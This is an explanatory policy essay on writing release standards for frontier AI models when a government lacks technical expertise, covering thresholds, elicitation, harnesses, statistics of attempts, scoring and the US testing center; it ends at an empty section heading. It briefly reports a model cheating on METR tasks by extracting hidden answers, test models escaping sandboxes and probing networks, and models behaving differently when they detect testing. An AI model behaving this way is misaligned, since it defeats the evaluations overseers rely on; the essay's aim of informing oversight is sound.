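# Writing safety standards for frontier AI models when the government lacks in-house technical expertise

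## What a release standard is and who is supposed to write it

A release standard is a written rule on what someone must measure, show and decide before an AI model becomes available, and who may have access to it. A simple one might require a developer to test a new model's ability to break into computer networks, give the results to a government agency, and sell the model only to vetted customers until the agency replies. Few such rules exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI risk management as still largely voluntary, though a few regulatory regimes are beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

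The models at issue are *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. One frontier model from 2026 is Astra, which OpenAI submitted to the US government for review, as CBS News reported that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A model leaves the frontier once others overtake it, so a release standard has to cover a changing set of models.

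Governments take an interest because some of the models' capabilities are dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Developers still mostly decide for themselves how to respond to such findings. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. According to the Scripps News article *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. In the essay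 announcing the pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties.

### The vocabulary of a standard

A *threshold* is the measured result at which a standard requires a safeguard, a delay or a refusal of release. For example, a standard might allow a model that completes half of a set of simulated break-ins to be released only to security firms. A real threshold, whose value is secret, comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber capability to help decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". This category is narrower than "frontier model", because a model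 could lead the field in mathematics or biology and still fall below the cyber threshold.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model to show what it can do, including prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), repeated attempts and computing budget. A tester who meets a refusal might rewrite the instruction several times before concluding that the model cannot do the task. If testers make too little effort, the test understates the model's abilities, but they can also overstate them. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns evaluators against adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The score then reflects how well the prompts fit those questions, and the network counts this among the most common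 and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

A *harness* is the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. One harness might let a model run the program it has just written, read the error message and try again, while another might allow only one attempt without feedback. The same model can score very differently in the two. A threshold therefore means little unless the standard also specifies the elicitation and the harness, because two competent laboratories could otherwise disagree about whether the same model crosses it.

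Standards also differ in what they prescribe. A *process standard* prescribes steps and documents, such as "test the model for cyber capabilities before release and keep the records." An *outcome standard* sets a measurable result, such as "the model must refuse 99 in 100 of these requests for help with an attack." The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets administrative policy for US federal agencies, tells them in Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, to prefer standards that state required results without fixing the methods, where that is feasible and appropriate. OMB also acknowledges that many standards mix the two.

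It is far from clear that outcome standards are feasible for frontier models. Car safety regulators can run dummies into walls, measure the effect on the body and use the data to set national standards. AI testers have nothing so dependable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents, said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a huge mistake it made on the way. An agent could make such a mistake and still meet an outcome standard based on that check. A process standard avoids the problem of choosing the right number, but a developer can complete every step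 and still release a dangerous model.

### Tests, guidelines, standards and rules

Public debate often uses "standard" for four different things, and they have different authors.

A *test* produces a finding about one version of one model under one set of conditions. Developers run most tests. Government laboratories run some, as do third-party assessors, which are outside both the developer and the agency that decides. If a test finds that a model solves 30 of 40 hacking exercises, the finding may be correct and still not settle whether 30 is too many.

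A *technical guideline* is advice on how to test, or on how to handle what a test turns up. Government laboratories usually write it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, published a draft guideline, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing center for frontier models, wrote it. In autumn 2026 NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Such advice is not binding, and it does not necessarily settle anything about release. The international network's *Best Practice* excludes the interpretation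 of results from its scope, so an evaluator who followed it fully would have a careful measurement but no instruction on what to do about it.

A *voluntary standard* is a text that a committee has agreed on for common and repeated use. Circular A-119 sets conditions for the committees whose work federal agencies should prefer. Interested parties must be able to take part, no single interest may dominate, and members need fair procedures and a way to appeal. Consensus means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. A standard for frontier models needs a shared list of the early capabilities that warn of dangerous ones, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) outlines who could write it. Companies would first agree on the list through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. National or regional bodies would then continue the work (NIST in the United States, CEN and CENELEC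 in the European Union, the British Standards Institution in the United Kingdom), and the international organizations ISO and IEC could follow.

Government laboratories sometimes contribute to the committees' work. In 2025 NIST asked for comments on the outline of a "zero draft" on AI testing, which it intended to fit with present and future ISO/IEC standards. This is one reason for the confusion over names, since a laboratory can test a model, publish a guideline and draft text for a committee in the same year without having issued a standard. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) its name, assigns it evaluations, guidelines and help to industry in developing voluntary standards, but does not list binding rules among its tasks.

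A *binding rule* is one that a developer must obey by law. Binding rules are written by legislatures or by agencies that a legislature has authorized to write them. New York and California have passed laws that regulate frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Executive Order 14409 instead sets up a voluntary framework and expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. The administration finished that framework by the beginning of August 2026 and kept it confidential. CBS News found that outsiders could not tell what the government was asking companies to meet, so they also cannot tell whether the framework prescribes steps or results.

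An agency with the power to regulate can cite a committee's voluntary standard in a regulation, which makes the standard binding on everyone the regulation covers. A government short of experts can get a lot of technical text this way. Circular A-119 encourages the practice, partly to save agencies the cost of developing their own standards, and singles out test methods and sampling procedures as suitable material. But it leaves the level of acceptable risk, which in a release standard is the threshold, for the agency to decide.

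### What in-house expertise means

In-house expertise here means that a government's own staff can design and run a test of a frontier model and judge whether someone else's test is credible. This is different from knowing the industry. The Associated Press observed that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the venture capitalists who led White House AI policy early in Trump's second term, had expertise in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of models.

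Technical staff also differ in the kind of expertise they have. *General technical competence* covers statistics, software engineering, computer security and the science of measurement. A good government laboratory has plenty of it, and it is enough for many tasks. A competent statistician can work out how many test questions a comparison needs, and a competent engineer can keep logs that allow someone else to repeat the run. *Frontier experience* means having personally trained, tested or attacked models of the current leading generation. It matters most where there is little written guidance. *Best Practice* covers only existing automated tests, which the international network expects to be among the first that a new evaluator will run. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how far a model helps a person carry out a task, and refers readers to other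 documents for several of these. The omitted tests bear most directly on whether a model is safe to release. A person who has run them on recent models is more likely to notice that a low score came from a clumsy prompt or a broken tool.

Most people with frontier experience work at a few companies, and the most obvious reason is that those companies control access to the models. Before release, a model exists only on its developer's computers. The developer has commercial reasons to keep what it knows to itself, and it can limit what outside evaluators see. Computing power is also scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the Associated Press reports that CAISI's entire allocation is $10 million a year. A testing center can examine such a system without building one, but engineers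 learn much of what they know about these models by training them, which they can do only at organizations that can afford it. These companies can also pay far more than a civil service salary.

Concentration also has an advantage for governments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because so few firms build frontier systems, the law can follow their work without a massive near-term increase in state capacity. A small team can keep in touch with a handful of developers. This advantage lasts only as long as the industry stays concentrated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that the UK AI Security Institute, a testing body, would have to grow significantly if frontier progress spread to many more companies.

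Some governments do have such experts. Transformer reports in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. According to the article, the center lacks money, authority and influence. If so, hiring more experts would solve only part of the problem.

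### Four kinds of disruption

A government can have the right people and still lose the use of them. Four events that are easy to lump together do different damage:

- A stop-work order is a formal instruction to a contractor or unit to suspend work, so that people keep their posts while tests and drafts stand still.
- An order to stop publishing lets the work go on but keeps the results from outsiders. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to halt publication of its model assessments while it continued to evaluate models internally, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
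- A furlough sends employees home for a time, usually without pay and often because funding has lapsed; a layoff ends their jobs.
- The loss of leaders or specialists takes away particular people while the unit carries on, as when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI in April 2026.

### Writing a standard without being able to apply it

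Governments adopt technical standards written by others and let others check compliance. Circular A-119 treats reliance on private expertise as a goal of federal policy. By that reasoning, an agency without experience with frontier AI would take the test methods from a committee, have developers or third-party assessors run the tests, and read the reports.

The same circular, though, lists the agency's own ability to use a standard and enforce compliance with it among the factors to weigh before adopting one. This factor matters unusually much for frontier models, because an agency that cannot run the test has to choose its threshold from other people's measurements, many of them made by the companies that the threshold would restrain. When a developer reports a score just under the threshold, the agency needs to find out whether the model is weak or the testing failed to bring out its full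 capability. It also has to notice when new models have made the old test useless. A government might be able to write a standard it could not itself apply by borrowing experts for all of this, or it might need at least a few people of its own who have done the work.

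## What a usable release standard must specify, and what its authors must know

Suppose an agency wants to keep models that can break into company networks away from criminals. Its first draft might read, "Before release, the developer must show that the model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack." This draft doesn't specify which tasks to test, which harness to use or how many attempts the model gets. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a threshold as specific enough if several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it.

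An author who has never tested a model tends to fail this check by leaving out the test conditions, because a score looks to them like a property of the model alone. People who have run the tests have seen the score change with the software around the model, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success. If the standard doesn't specify these conditions, the developer has to choose them in order to run the test, and can choose them in its own favor without breaking a rule.

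### Which models and which releases

Regulators have often defined coverage by the computing power used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models whose annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. An agency without AI experts can check computing and financial figures, but neither tracks danger closely, because a model's abilities also depend on the tools and computing budget that users give it after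 training.

Defining release is harder because developers usually widen access in stages. Their own staff use the model first, then selected partners, then paying customers through an API, a connection that lets them send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Some developers also publish the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Someone who thinks of release as the day a product goes on sale may not notice that "This standard applies to advanced models released to the public" leaves unclear which stages it covers. Harm can start before anyone outside the developer has access. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists among recent safety lapses test models that escaped their sealed environments and probed external networks.

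*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes the type of release in its estimate of harm. Exposure from a public API is set at 1. The value for vetted customer access is below 1, and the value for open weights can be above 1 because users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety layers and build it into autonomous tools. The order is convincing, but the sizes are the researchers' guesses, and they acknowledge that their evidence is weakest here. A usable clause can name the stages without specifying how much riskier each one is: "The developer must complete the tests in Annex A before it gives the model to (a) staff outside the testing team, (b) named partners, (c) customers through an API, or (d) anyone who downloads the weights. Approval for one stage does not cover the next." Open weights need a separate stage because the developer cannot withdraw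 them after release.

### The harm, and the capability that stands for it

A release standard needs to specify a model capability as a proxy for harm, because legislators may define harms that testers cannot cause in a laboratory. California's SB 53, for example, concerns catastrophic risks such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that frontier developers' criteria for acceptable risk usually refer to what a model can do, and seldom to how likely or severe a harm would be.

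Anterola and colleagues try to connect the two. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attacks per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the average harm from a success, then compare the product with and without AI. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $2 million, and a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, expected annual harm rises from $20 million to $60 million. An attack has several phases and fails if any one of them fails, so the chances multiply. A five-phase attack succeeds 33% of the time if each phase has an 80% chance of success, and 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance. Testing each skill in isolation would show only the small gain at each phase, not the near doubling of the overall success rate.

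The same researchers compared the companies' cyber thresholds and found that they use different measures. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much severe harm a model could add compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having settled on a threshold. The researchers could not derive a number for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin.

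A release standard should measure added risk against a fixed baseline. If it says only that a model "must not significantly increase the risk that existing models already pose," each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, while the total risk climbs. People who have tested several generations of models will recognize this problem, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can hide such a rise. A standard with a fixed baseline could say: "The harm is more than $1 billion in damage from intrusions into company networks, beyond what attackers could do with the tools available on 1 January 2026. The capability tested as a proxy for this harm is taking over a simulated company network without human help, starting from one compromised computer."

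### The test tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test of roughly this capability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

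The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Failures need equally careful interpretation. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls physical equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing parts, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

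A clause such as "The developer must run recognized cybersecurity benchmarks" encourages the wrong tests. An outsider tends to choose the best-known benchmarks, and developers may have trained their models on those questions. Well-known tests also become too easy. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, in the institute's set of shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST addressed the problem of exposed test questions in July 2026 with a testbed that uses sequestered data. A clause could deal with both problems: "The agency will test the model on three simulated networks that it has not published, at least one of them with active monitoring and live incident response. When any model completes a network in more than half of its attempts, the agency must replace that network within six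 months."

### Elicitation and the harness

Models read and write text in fragments called *tokens*, and a tester has to decide how many a model may use. UK AISI allowed 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, so its 3 successes in 10 attempts may understate what it can do with more tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports how such choices affected results at UK AISI, where researchers gave up to 12 models large token budgets on seven sets of tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On a software engineering test whose usual budget was already large, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points. All ten models tested on short hacking exercises were still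 improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so evaluators who keep a budget that was adequate for one generation can underestimate the next.

The researchers also let models submit one answer after another. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added about 9 points when models got no feedback and about 25 when the researchers told them whether each answer was right. A real attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, which is a reason to allow feedback in a hacking test.

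The harness can matter even more than the budget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries. These two best scores came at different reasoning-effort settings, but that does not explain the gap, since at the low setting Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

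OpenAI's engineers had noticed the problem in July, when an earlier model's poor results puzzled them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they found in the game records that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarized the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They knew that their company trained and sold the model with these features switched on, which someone without that experience might never have thought to check. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, however, and ARC Prize had deliberately chosen a plain harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms.

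Officials who get their numbers from the press could easily confuse the two setups. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the figures came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

A standard that says only "The developer must make reasonable efforts to elicit the model's full capabilities" leaves all of this open. A release standard is about how much damage a model could do, so the tester needs the most effective setup that a plausible attacker could afford. An inexperienced author who notices the gap may instead prescribe one plain harness and one token budget for everybody, in the name of fairness. That approach suits ranking models or following a trend. UK AISI limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that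 it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A usable clause for a release standard might read: "The tester must use both the agency's harness and the best harness the developer offers its customers, keep the model's reasoning between actions, and report results at 10, 30 and 100 million tokens. If results are still rising at 100 million, the tester must report them as a lower limit."

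A developer can accept that its elicitation should match the efforts of likely attackers and still be vague about how it will do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 75% on this criterion. The assessors credited the company for tying its effort to attackers' resources, but wanted to know what resources it assumed they had and how much computing power it would spend on fine-tuning.

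### The number of attempts

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If three succeed, the estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, assuming that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The lower limit, 6.7%, is the true rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit, 65%, is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

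A clause such as "The model must never complete the simulated attack in testing" leaves the number of attempts to the developer. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 0.7 probability of failing any one attempt. A developer that ran three attempts would therefore have a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no successes and clearing the model. With ten attempts, that chance would fall to about 3% (0.7¹⁰).

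To rule out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 straight failures. A model with a 5% success rate would fail 58 times in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, which is slightly too high. For 59 failures, the probability falls to 4.8%.

| Attempts, with no success allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 30% | At a true rate of 5% | At a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
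| 3 | 34% | 86% | 97% |
| 10 | 3% | 60% | 90% |
| 59 | almost 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

Low rates matter because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Strict tests take a lot of compute, however. At 100 million tokens per attempt, a test of 59 attempts with no successes allowed could use 5.9 billion tokens, and it would also stop 45% of models with a true rate of 1%. An agency that found this too harsh could allow one success in 93 attempts, which gives the same protection against a 5% rate and lets through 76% of models with a 1% rate.

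The same arithmetic applies to reports of perfect behavior. OpenAI says that Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, did so 48% of the time. After 20 runs without a violation, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without one, the limit would be 1%. A usable clause states how many attempts are required: "The tester must run at least 93 attempts, spread evenly over three networks, and report every one."

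A good statistician could write that clause without knowing anything about AI. The instruction to spread the attempts across networks comes closer to requiring experience with frontier models, because 93 attempts on one network mainly show how the model does on that network.

### What counts as a success

On The Last Ones, a test with a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 30% of its attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, or 69%. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished and averaged 16 steps. Opus 4.6 therefore scores 0% if the standard counts finished attacks and 50% if it counts steps.

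Cheating makes a bigger difference. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

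| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a standard had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would have depended on the scoring rule. A requirement such as "The tester must report the model's success rate" does not specify a scoring rule, and an author who has never read a model's attempts has little reason to expect to need one.

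It is not obvious how a hacking test should score a model that takes control of the target through an unplanned fault in the test software. The model has failed the intended exercise, but it has also shown that it can find and exploit a fault, so I would count this as a success in a test of dangerous capability.

A usable clause specifies how to count successes: "The tester must read the full record of every attempt. An attempt counts as a success if the model gains control of the target by any means, including a fault in the test environment. The tester must separately list successes that relied on such a fault." Even a complete record may not show how a model behaves outside testing, since models may behave differently when they detect a test.

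### The threshold and the margin for error

A standard that requires the model's success rate to be below 50% treats the measured score as exact. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, Mythos Preview would pass, although its true rate could be as high as 65%. The standard could instead require the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 50%. Mythos Preview would fail that test after ten attempts. If it went on to succeed 30 times in 100, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%, and it would pass. Under this second wording, uncertainty counts against the developer, who therefore has a reason to pay for more attempts.

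A threshold also has to lie within the range the test can measure. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take a person 16 hours or more. If an official wrote a 40-hour threshold into a standard, nobody could reliably tell whether a model had crossed it.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on thresholds when they design a test, not while it is running. Its sample threshold is a model that can, 10% of the time, write code to spread through a network and cause damage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% on laboratory questions is strong evidence that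 a model lacks expert-level skill, because novices reach 60%. A higher score doesn't show that the model has that skill and only leads to more testing.

None of these methods shows whether the acceptable rate is 50%, 10% or 5%. That depends on how much harm the public should tolerate and how well success in a simulation predicts success against a real company.

### Safeguards

A model can score low on a test of dangerous capabilities because it refuses the tasks, even if it is able to do them. If a developer tests the version it plans to sell and the model declines the hacking exercises, the developer will report a low score, but users who get around the refusals will have the full capability. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which safeguards were active in each test and how hard the testers tried to get around them. Ideally, developers would test the model both with and without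 safeguards. Safeguards don't always lower scores. In two chemical and biological tests, an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

"The developer must implement robust safeguards" gives a tester nothing to check. A better clause would be: "A model that crosses the threshold may go only to customers whose identity the developer has verified. A team that did not build the safeguards must spend at least 400 hours trying to get prohibited help from the model. The developer must fix every weakness the team finds, and the team must then try again." For a model with open weights, the agency should ignore any filter that runs on the developer's computers, because users will run their own copies without it.

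*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories, and the security and health agencies match safeguards to levels on a common hazard scale, similar to the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens. People writing standards would then not each have to invent a list of safeguards, but whoever writes the scale would still need to know which safeguards hold up under attack.

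### Who tests, and with what access

A standard that requires only that an independent third party evaluate the model lets the developer decide what the evaluator sees. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much more a standard needs to specify. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, instructions for the harness and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

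An inexperienced author tends to judge independence by who owns and pays the tester, and to overlook the tester's access and right to publish. A clause could cover both access and publication: "The tester must have 20 working days with the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and the developer's harness instructions. The developer may remove trade secrets from the tester's report but may not remove or delay its conclusions." Without a binding clause like this, developers can skip outside evaluations, as the Associated Press notes.

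### Who decides, by when, and with what appeal

A standard that reads "the agency may delay a release that raises serious concerns" names no official, sets no deadline and specifies no consequence if the agency does nothing. Anthropic's draft federal bill is much more definite. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. According to Business Today, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. The procedure is clear, but the bill's harm threshold gives a judge no way to decide whether 3 successes in 10 attempts amount to an "imminent" danger.

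The person who sets a threshold should not be the only one who applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes Executive Order 14409 for having the NSA director do both, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. A clause that avoids these problems might read: "The director must decide within 30 days of receiving the complete results and publish the reasons. If the director does not decide in time, the model stays at its current stage of release for up to 30 more days, after which the developer may proceed. The developer may appeal to a panel that includes two experienced testers who did not work on the case." Lawyers can draft most of this, but they may need help defining "complete results", since a developer could otherwise start the 30-day period by submitting results from a test of only three attempts.

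### Updates, monitoring and an expiry date

A rule that says "The developer must retest after releasing a major new version" relies on the developer's own version numbers. Soon after its original tests, UK AISI received a newer *checkpoint* (a later saved state of the same model) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower, a simulation the earlier checkpoint had never completed, in 3 of 10. The increase on The Last Ones could, on its own, be luck, because the 95% interval for 6 in 10 runs from 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the interval for the earlier result. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. A model can also become more capable without further training, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when OpenAI changed two settings.

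A release standard for frontier AI needs review more often than every five years, an interval that might suit slower technologies. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on substantially exceeded both trends. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers it feasible to set thresholds for current and near-future models, but expects developers to reassess them regularly.

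A usable clause specifies which events require new tests or a report, and when the standard expires: "The developer must repeat the tests after any further training, after adding tools or memory features, after raising the token limit for customers, and in any case every 90 days. It must report any attack in which the model played a material part, and must do so within 72 hours of learning of the attack. This standard expires after 12 months unless the agency reissues it with new test networks."

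### Can non-experts write the process and leave the numbers to others?

An agency might argue that it could write a process standard without frontier experience. It could require developers to set a threshold in advance, disclose the harness, report every attempt with an uncertainty interval and give outsiders access, all without choosing a single number about AI. *STREAM* shows how much a process standard can specify. McCaslin and colleagues wrote its 28 criteria for what a report must contain so that different reviewers would usually agree on whether a report complies. They clarified the wording after five people tried a near-final version on two real reports.

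Under such a standard, a developer could not say that a model "never" did something without disclosing that it had tested only three attempts, and outsiders could see which harness produced a score. Requirements to disclose a budget or scoring rule also stay useful longer than requirements to use a particular one. Even specialists cannot yet defend a number for biological weapons, so a process standard may be the best available there. An agency can also adopt a good checklist that it lacked the expertise to write. *STREAM* drew on authors from METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and other research groups, and on 23 outside experts.

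A process standard cannot settle whether a model is safe enough. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy *STREAM* even if the tests it describes are highly flawed, provided that readers can find the flaws. Somebody must therefore be able to find them, and the same is true if the agency asks for a *safety case*, a structured argument that a particular model is safe enough for a particular release. Officials can check that every heading is there, but it takes experience to notice that the test harness discarded the model's reasoning.

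A government that leaves the numbers to others must also decide who sets them. SB 53 requires developers to specify their own measurable thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The cyber thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compared show what can happen when each company chooses its own. A process standard can require a company to set a threshold and keep to it, but can't stop the company from setting it too high.

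Lawyers, statisticians and ordinary engineers can write most of the clauses on coverage, the number of attempts, deadlines and appeals, but the agency needs someone who has tested recent models to write those on tasks, elicitation, scoring, safeguards and retesting. An agency unsure of its draft could ask two laboratories to apply it to the same model and see whether they reach the same answer. If they did not, the agency would need someone who could work out why.

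## The US testing center from 2023 to 2026

The US officials best placed to explain such a disagreement work at CAISI, NIST's testing center for frontier models. Since 2024 they have tested American and Chinese models and written several guidelines. In 2026 the center lost two directors, took down an announcement about its agreements with three companies, was told to stop publishing model assessments, and changed its name.

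### Founding and first agreements

The Commerce Department set up the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, shortly after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The institute could not compel a company to hand over a model. According to the Associated Press, leading developers instead agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

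This access lets civil servants gain experience with frontier models without working for a developer. Late in 2024 the institute and its UK counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST still lists the reports on the two models among the center's publications. The agreements were voluntary, however, and the companies could release a model whatever the testers found.

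The institute also wrote advice for developers, which NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) presents as support for the responsible design, deployment and use of advanced models. The first guideline, NIST AI 800-1, appeared as a draft in July 2024. It deals with "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that people could also misuse to cause serious harm. According to NIST, it covers how to identify, measure and reduce risks to public safety and national security throughout a model's life. It comes closest of the center's documents to a release standard, although developers may ignore it. After more than 70 experts commented, the staff issued a second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which added an appendix on evaluating models.

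### Layoffs, a new mandate and a shutdown

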